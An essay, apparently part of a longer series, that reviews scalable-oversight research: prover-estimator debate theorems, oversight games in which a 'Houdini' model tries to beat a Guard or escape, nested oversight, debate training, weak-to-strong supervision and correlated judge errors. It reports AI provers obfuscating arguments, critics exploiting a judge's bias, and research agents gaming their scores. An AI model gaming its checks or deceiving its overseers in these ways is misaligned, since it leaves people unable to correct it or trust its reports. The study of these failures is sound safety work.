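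5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with a higher stake. After d splits, a human judges the last subclaim, and the verdict replaces the new probability.

The prover has to supply its evidence for the last subclaim before the human makes a judgment, and without seeing the rest of the debate. This stops the prover from fitting the evidence to the path the debate took.

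In the example with ten intervals, exactly one contains a factor. The estimator gives "x is prime" a probability of 0. After the split, it gives equal probability to the ten cases in which exactly one interval has a factor. Each subclaim that an interval has no factor then has a probability of 0.9, but the probability that all ten are true is still 0, so the estimates are consistent. If the estimator had treated the subclaims as independent, they would have implied a probability of about 0.35 that x is prime, and the prover could have collected a reward for claiming that 0 was too low.

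The prover picks an interval and splits it into ten smaller ones. The estimator now gives each new subclaim a probability of 0.99. Suppose that the human can judge claims about intervals of this size and that the stake is 1.

| Prover's statement about 0.99 | Subclaim is true (99%) | Subclaim is false (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0 |
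| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prover can't do better than zero on average, because it doesn't know where the factor is either. A dishonest prover gains almost nothing unless it can locate an error in the estimator's probabilities, whereas in ordinary debate an honest opponent loses unless it can locate the flaw.

### Where outcome indistinguishability enters

The estimator gives each of the ten subclaims a probability of 0.9, which is wrong for all of them, since the correct probability is 1 for nine and 0 for the other. But the protocol only requires that this prover be unable to distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth.

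For a question x, let h(x) be the estimator's distribution over the answers to the subclaims. The requirement is that, for every test f in a class F,

|mean of f(x, z, h(x)) over true answers z − mean of f(x, z′, h(x)) over answers z′ drawn from h(x)| < δ

This is outcome indistinguishability with sample access, because the tests take h(x) as input. The outcome is now a combination of q answers instead of a single yes or no, and a test may return any number from −1 to 1. The class F contains small circuits that can call the prover's strategy. The function that computes the prover's reward in each round is one of these tests. If the prover earned more than 2δ on average in a round, that test would distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, which the requirement rules out.

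In the earlier audits, the developer supplied the predictor and the auditor supplied the tests. Here the estimator supplies the predictor on the auditor's behalf, and the optimizer's strategy determines the tests. As in encryption, but unlike in lending, an error does no damage if the opponent can't find it, so the class of tests has to cover only what this prover can do.

The proof constructs the estimator by repeated correction, much like the medical board's audit-and-update algorithm. But each correction uses the true answers to the subclaims, which take exponential computation to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but training has to find one another way.

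### Provability and stability

The guarantee for honest provers has two conditions. One is that the argument must be *provable*, meaning that a single prover in the permitted class can correctly answer the original question and every subclaim. The factoring argument fails this condition because the prover can't say which interval has a factor.

An argument is *ρ-stable* if errors in its subclaims can grow by at most a factor of ρ in the conclusion. That is, if the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the errors are related.

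In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. With 12 studies, 8 support it, and the claim fails if 2 of those 8 are flawed. The most efficient way to overturn the claim is to choose 2 of the 8 at random and make them flawed. Each of the 8 is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the conclusion is wrong with certainty, so ρ = 4. If 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one flawed study is enough to overturn the claim, and ρ = 50. If an argument needs all of its q subclaims to be true, ρ = q.

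The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the earlier version, in which subclaim errors below a fixed size ε were not supposed to flip the conclusion. Barnes read the original definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims, which would exclude any argument in which errors accumulate. The new definition allows errors to grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level. The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ per round, instead of by a separately chosen factor of at least 1/ε. The estimator now gives one joint distribution for all the subclaims, instead of giving each subclaim a probability that could depend on the earlier ones.

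### Completeness and soundness

*Completeness* means that honesty pays. If the argument is provable and ρ-stable, each with probability at least 1 − γ over the questions, then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions some prover can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against every estimator, however powerful. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4^6 = 1/4,096.

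Suppose an estimator gives a true answer a probability of 0. This lets it avoid the initial reward of 1/4,096. To avoid contradicting itself after the first split, it must be wrong by at least 1/4 on some subclaim, because errors grow by at most a factor of 4 from the subclaims to the original claim. The honest prover picks the subclaim with the largest error, and the stake rises fourfold.

| Check | Stake | Smallest error the estimator can have | Its loss if it is now corrected |
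|---|---|---|---|
| After split 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| After split 2 | 1/256 | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| After split 3 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 |
| After split 4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/1,024 |
| After split 5 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1/1,024 |
| Human verdict | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |

No matter when the estimator starts reporting truthfully, it loses at least 1/1,024, four times the loss it had avoided. If it never does, it takes the same loss when the human gives the verdict.

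*Soundness* means that dishonesty doesn't pay. For every prover in the class, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The estimator's size is on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. Each gate in its circuit may call a prover in the class. A prover that is always wrong therefore earns at most η on average.

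Soundness doesn't require provability or stability, because a prover that uses an obfuscated argument receives too little reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. Without it, the protocol may fail to reward a correct answer, but it still won't reward a false one on average.

The one exception is that a prover can make an argument more stable by supporting each claim with several pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Safety then depends on the pieces being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, five studies that rely on the same faulty dataset can outvote one good study.

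### What the estimator costs

The payoffs favour honesty only if η is smaller than the honest prover's guaranteed 1/4,096. The factor 1/η² in the estimator's size is then at least 4,096², or about 17 million.

That is the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium if η = ε/ρ^(d+1). For 95 percent accuracy, ε is 0.01 and the factor rises to about 170 billion. The theorem also requires the argument to be provable on all but about one in 400,000 questions, and stable on all but about the same fraction. Few real collections of questions are likely to meet that standard.

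The number of subclaims matters even more, because the estimator has to write out 2^q probabilities. With three subclaims, q·2^(3q) is 1,536, but with the 12 studies as subclaims it is about 825 billion. If the unspecified constant is 1 and η is 1/4,096, the bound for 12 subclaims and five splits is about 3.5 × 10^20 × n. Writing out the whole argument would take only 12^5 = 248,832 basic steps.

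At this size, checking everything would take far less computation. Larger arguments don't necessarily help. Each additional level multiplies the length of the full argument by q and the bound on the estimator's size by about ρ², because η also has to shrink. The bound can therefore become smaller than the argument's length only if q is greater than ρ², which means more than 16 subclaims when ρ = 4. These are upper bounds, so a good estimator might be much smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how large it has to be.

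### An auditor as capable as the optimizer

The human in this protocol can be much weaker than the prover, because the human only judges the last subclaim. The estimator, however, must be able to use the prover's abilities and needs additional computation as well. The protocol therefore depends on how two AI systems compare, rather than on how a person compares with an AI system, and the auditor's system needs the advantage.

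A developer can arrange this by using two copies of the same model and giving the estimator more computation. An outside auditor who can't run the developer's model has no comparable option. The theorem measures the estimator's size in calls to the prover, so it covers provers of any strength, but only if the estimator can make those calls.

Suppose the prover chose the two primes itself and knows which interval contains a factor. If the estimator gives every interval a 0.9 probability of containing no factor, the prover can always pick one without a factor and say "too low". An estimator that can't run the prover's strategy keeps losing this way. An estimator that can run the strategy can find the interval the prover would pick and raise its probability. After it repeats this for the prover's next choices, only the interval with the factor is left at the lower probability.

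In the discussion of the 2025 post, a commenter asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the guarantee needs some version of "B knows what A knows", where A is the prover and B the estimator. He thinks the prover shouldn't be able to hide things if the two models are similar and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is stronger or very different, he expects there to be arguments the estimator can't defend against.

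The order of moves also favours the auditor's side, because the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. Game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. To imitate this order in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. They also suggest using the prover's average payoff to check whether training has worked. If payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing the standard error of the average to 1/4,096 would take about 170,000 debates.

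### Objections to the guarantee

Barnes, who helped describe obfuscated arguments, argues that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. She had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol can easily avoid rewarding obfuscation if it also rejects honest arguments that look similar. Her objection still applies under the new definition of stability, though in a different form. An argument that needs all q of its subclaims can now count as stable, but with ρ = q. The honest payoff then shrinks as fast as the full argument grows, so the protocol saves nothing.

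How serious this is depends on how often the truth has stable support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that it often does in empirical science but usually doesn't in mathematical proofs, and that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts. It is less clear what would count as independent evidence for advice about which experiment to run next. A prover also can't create stability by encoding a claim so that any error spreads across many subclaims. Irving points out that the prover must know the answers to the new subclaims, which is why provability is a separate condition.

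Debate may also miss some of what models know. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge reached through step-by-step reasoning, which debate can check, and knowledge that comes from generalizing over data. An expert can be justifiably confident for reasons that can't be broken into steps a layperson could verify. I think this limits debate more than the size of the estimator does, because more computation doesn't help if no argument exists that people can follow.

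The human verdict can be wrong too. If people tend to reject any claim that sounds negative, the prover can steer the debate towards claims they misjudge, because it writes and selects the subclaims. Irving accepts that systematic bias is a major issue. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees about how training explores possible behaviour.

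### A simpler protocol for the same problems

The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on a particular one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, 2026) gives a protocol that works for every individual question and covers the same class of stable problems.

The first debater again splits a claim into subclaims, but also says which of them are true. The second debater can win immediately by showing that the conclusion depends too much on a few subclaims, as when a bare majority of 50 out of 99 papers supports it. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims combine.

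Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the papers support a claim, when at most half do. At least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported, so a random choice among the papers said to support the claim picks a misreported one with a probability of at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Over five splits, the second debater catches the lie with a probability of at least (1/4)^5 = 1/1,024. Each run ends in a human judgement, and about 4,700 runs are enough to catch the lie 99 percent of the time.

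The second debater doesn't estimate anything, so this protocol needs neither outcome indistinguishability nor an opponent with the prover's knowledge. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flaw reliably. A protocol would have to exploit some structure in how people judge to need far fewer than the 1,024 queries in the example. For stable problems, this protocol seems a better starting point than prover-estimator debate.

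### Whether training finds the right strategies

Neither protocol guarantees that training will produce the strategies its theorems describe. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it one verdict at a time. The paper shows that in some cases debaters that oppose each other can't learn the correct answers, while debaters that cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

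They also find that learning from debate can be very sensitive to a judge's errors. In ordinary online learning, if 1 percent of the feedback is wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about 1 percent. In debate, there are problems where the best learner makes 10 mistakes if the judge is perfect, and on the order of 10 more for every wrong verdict if it isn't. If the judge is wrong in 100 of 10,000 debates, the learner could make about 1,000 mistakes, an error rate of 10 percent. This is a worst case for a general model of debate, not a result about the prover-estimator protocol.

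Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator with small Llama models. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long texts, and larger language models replaced the human judge. They updated the estimator after every batch and the prover after every fifth batch.

The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its probabilities didn't steadily improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50 percent each time. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't do clearly better than the one with 1 billion.

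Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, not just from scale. Their experiment is weak evidence for this explanation. They list small models, short debates and noisy verdicts among its limitations. A prover that can't split a claim coherently also doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. In addition, they trained the estimator directly on the judge's answers to the subclaims rather than on the protocol's payoffs, and they never tested it against deliberately obfuscated arguments.

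## Oversight games between models of unequal strength

Prover-estimator debate needs an estimator that can use the prover's abilities. In practice the overseer may be the weaker model, and experiments are needed to find out how often it then succeeds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) has up to 14 language models play four games against one another. In each game, a *Guard* tries to maintain oversight and a *Houdini* tries to defeat it.

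| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general strength |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As villagers, find the one hidden enemy among them | Helps both, the Guard more |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Helps the Guard only |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | Helps both, the Houdini more |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps mainly the Guard |

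### Ratings and win probabilities

The measure of general strength was each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Elo ratings come from chess. The tested models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. For each game, the researchers then fitted two further ratings to the results, one for the model's play as Guard (G) and one for its play as Houdini (H). The standard formula turns these into a probability:

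Pr[Guard wins] = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the Houdini's game rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins 1/(1 + 10) = 9.1 percent of games. The Guard wins 24 percent when the gap is 200 points and 36 percent when it is 100.

A lead in general strength can be worth more or less than this. Engels and colleagues model a game rating as flat, then rising in a straight line, then flat again as general strength increases. The first flat phase is like a toddler who gets slightly cleverer but still loses every chess game, and the second is like noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. They found all three phases in a simple counting game. Suppose each point of general strength adds half a point to the game rating, and equally strong models have equal game ratings. A general lead of 400 points over the Guard is then worth 200 points in the game, and the Guard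 wins 24 percent of the time instead of 9.1 percent.

### Many small steps or one large one

*Nested oversight* divides a large gap in strength between models into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted if the oversight succeeds and then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' success probabilities to get the overall probability of success.

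Suppose the last model is 400 points stronger than the first, and each point of general strength adds one point to both game ratings. Let the head start h be the number of points by which a model's rating as Guard exceeds its rating as Houdini. With n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

(1 + 10^((400/n − h)/400))^(−n)

| Guard's head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
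|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

With a head start of 400, a single step is an even contest. If a model halfway between the two serves as an intermediate overseer, the Guard is 200 points ahead in both steps, so it wins each with probability 0.76 and both with probability 0.577. Without a head start, the Guard is more likely to lose than win each step, so adding steps lowers its chance of winning them all.

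Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when models are equally good in both roles, and that the best number of steps increases with the gap in strength between the models when the game strongly favours the Guard. They also find that more steps help when the Guard's rating rises faster with general strength than the Houdini's, because the later steps are then easier.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, but a model that passes by mistake becomes the next overseer, and its errors can carry over. Catching a model in one game is also very different from having good reason to trust it as an overseer.

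### What the four games suggest at 400 points

With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate across a general gap of 400 points is 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. These figures overstate Debate's lead, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

All four figures are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis tested won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger models produced working faults more often but weren't better at hiding them. Their advantage should therefore stop growing once they can produce a working fault nearly every time, but the estimate assumes that it keeps growing.

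A model's general strength can also be a poor guide to its skill at oversight. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), five models supervised 87 runs by AI agents and could intervene. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, prevented the most net damage. They wrote at least five times as much reasoning per check as GPT-6.1 Sol. Only three of the ten pairwise differences between supervisors were statistically significant, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

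### Debate before a weaker judge

The judges in these games decided finished debates, and no model was trained on their verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker judge whose weights stayed fixed. One copy of the model solved a problem and another criticized the solution. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results and to train a comparison model.

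| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The judge itself solved 66.7 percent of these problems. Adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the first and last rows. More usefully, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as in the earlier experiments with reward models, so a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop. An even weaker judge led to faster over-optimization, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for this.

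The success depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without this limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting a bias in the judge. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default. They also mention a similar experiment by another group in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

A critic doesn't help every judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a model argues for its own answer without a critic. The paper's score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

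| Debater and judge | Debater's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first two pairs worked on logic puzzles and the others on programming problems. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But before relying on debate, a developer can measure whether the critic is better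 than the judge at recognizing right answers and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Debate can also limit the damage from bad advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges evaluated claims about Covid and the climate. A single adviser helped more than a debate when the adviser was right, but did much more harm when the adviser was wrong. Debate protected weaker judges the most. Judges seem to need some minimum ability, though. When seven judges ranked the same four debaters in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), six produced the same ranking and the weakest could not tell the debaters apart.

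### Weak teachers and strong students

In *weak-to-strong supervision*, the weaker model supplies training labels. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, the standard method first trains a small model on true labels. A large model then learns from the small model's labels, and a second copy of the large model learns from true labels to show what is possible. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

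(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 70 percent, and a copy of the student trained on true labels 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to raise this figure for a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap in judging which chat responses people prefer. Nine agents based on Anthropic's language model Claude then worked for a combined 800 hours and reached 0.97.

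The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they wanted, so 0.97 is a score on a test set they had optimized against. Some also raised their scores in ways the researchers had not foreseen, and the researchers disqualified the cases they detected. Performance on other tasks is better evidence. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the method brought no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

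A strong student can correct some of its teacher's errors. If the teacher mislabels 20 percent of examples at random, the student can still learn the underlying pattern from the rest, but it is likely to learn the mistake if the teacher always mislabels the same kind of example. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. The student first improves on its teacher, then reaches a ceiling set by the teacher's bias.

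The student can end up worse than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports this for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, when the teacher had learned from different data than it later labelled. A larger gap in size between teacher and student can also reduce what the student gains. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters gained more from a teacher of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion.

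### Errors that judge and judged share

A judge can't correct a mistake that it also makes. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge marks an answer as correct whenever it matches the judge's own. The judge answers 80 questions correctly, including 68 of the 70 that the model gets right. If the two never give the same wrong answer, the model's measured accuracy is 68 percent. If they give the same wrong answer to 15 questions, it is 83 percent.

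*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds this pattern in real models. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. So a judge can make this error even when it is stronger than the model under test. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same problem when one family of models both writes and grades clinical text.

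*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow. As a remedy, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests comparing each judge's verdicts on each model with true answers, which requires data that auditors often lack.

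### Average success and bounded tests

A weak overseer's success rate covers particular models on particular tasks, whereas outcome indistinguishability covers every test in a class, so it would be a mistake to treat the overseer as a small test and its success rate as a distinguishing advantage. Suppose a Guard always beats nine of ten Houdinis and always loses to the tenth. Its average success rate is 90 percent, but it offers no protection if a developer deploys the tenth. Training against the Guard would favour models like that one. Engels and colleagues only prompted their Houdinis to act as adversaries, so their results don't measure the effect of such training.

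An auditor can control the rate of misaligned behaviour more directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method for keeping this rate near a level chosen in advance. When one smaller GPT-5.4 model oversaw the full GPT-5.4 on programming tasks, the rate was 7.1 percent for a target of 5 percent and 21.4 percent for a target of 20 percent. These results are close to the targets, but they are averages over one set of tasks.

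The comparison with bounded tests can also understate what weak overseers can do. The theorems show that there are patterns no test of a given size can detect, such as the lender's parity, but not that a strong model's mistakes usually have this form. Where checking an answer is easier than producing it, a weaker party can catch errors made by a much stronger one. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute. Similarly, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

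Some claims have no short check. A user can run a program on one input and see whether the output is right, but an auditor may have to consider every possible input to rule out a hidden fault.

### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

Kenton and colleagues call their results "a positive update on the feasibility of debate". Engels and colleagues find Debate promising because better judges were more successful while stronger debaters gained nothing. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let AI agents work on research problems whose results are harder to score. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* goes further and suggests that weaker judges could meaningfully assess even superintelligent models, but its ranking of four debaters, none of them close to superintelligent, gives limited support for that claim.

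The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper by Engels and colleagues, is much more pessimistic. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it* (2025) reports his estimate of a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The researchers' summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, notes that success in their games falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. Even if oversight succeeds 90 percent of the time with each new generation of models, the chance that it never fails drops below one half after seven generations.

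The games are too simple to support a figure as specific as 90 percent, and the estimates for large gaps in strength lie far outside the data. The optimistic results are also limited, because the clearest ones come from mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with known answers. Developers would most need a weaker judge for tasks without known answers, where they couldn't easily tell whether it was working.
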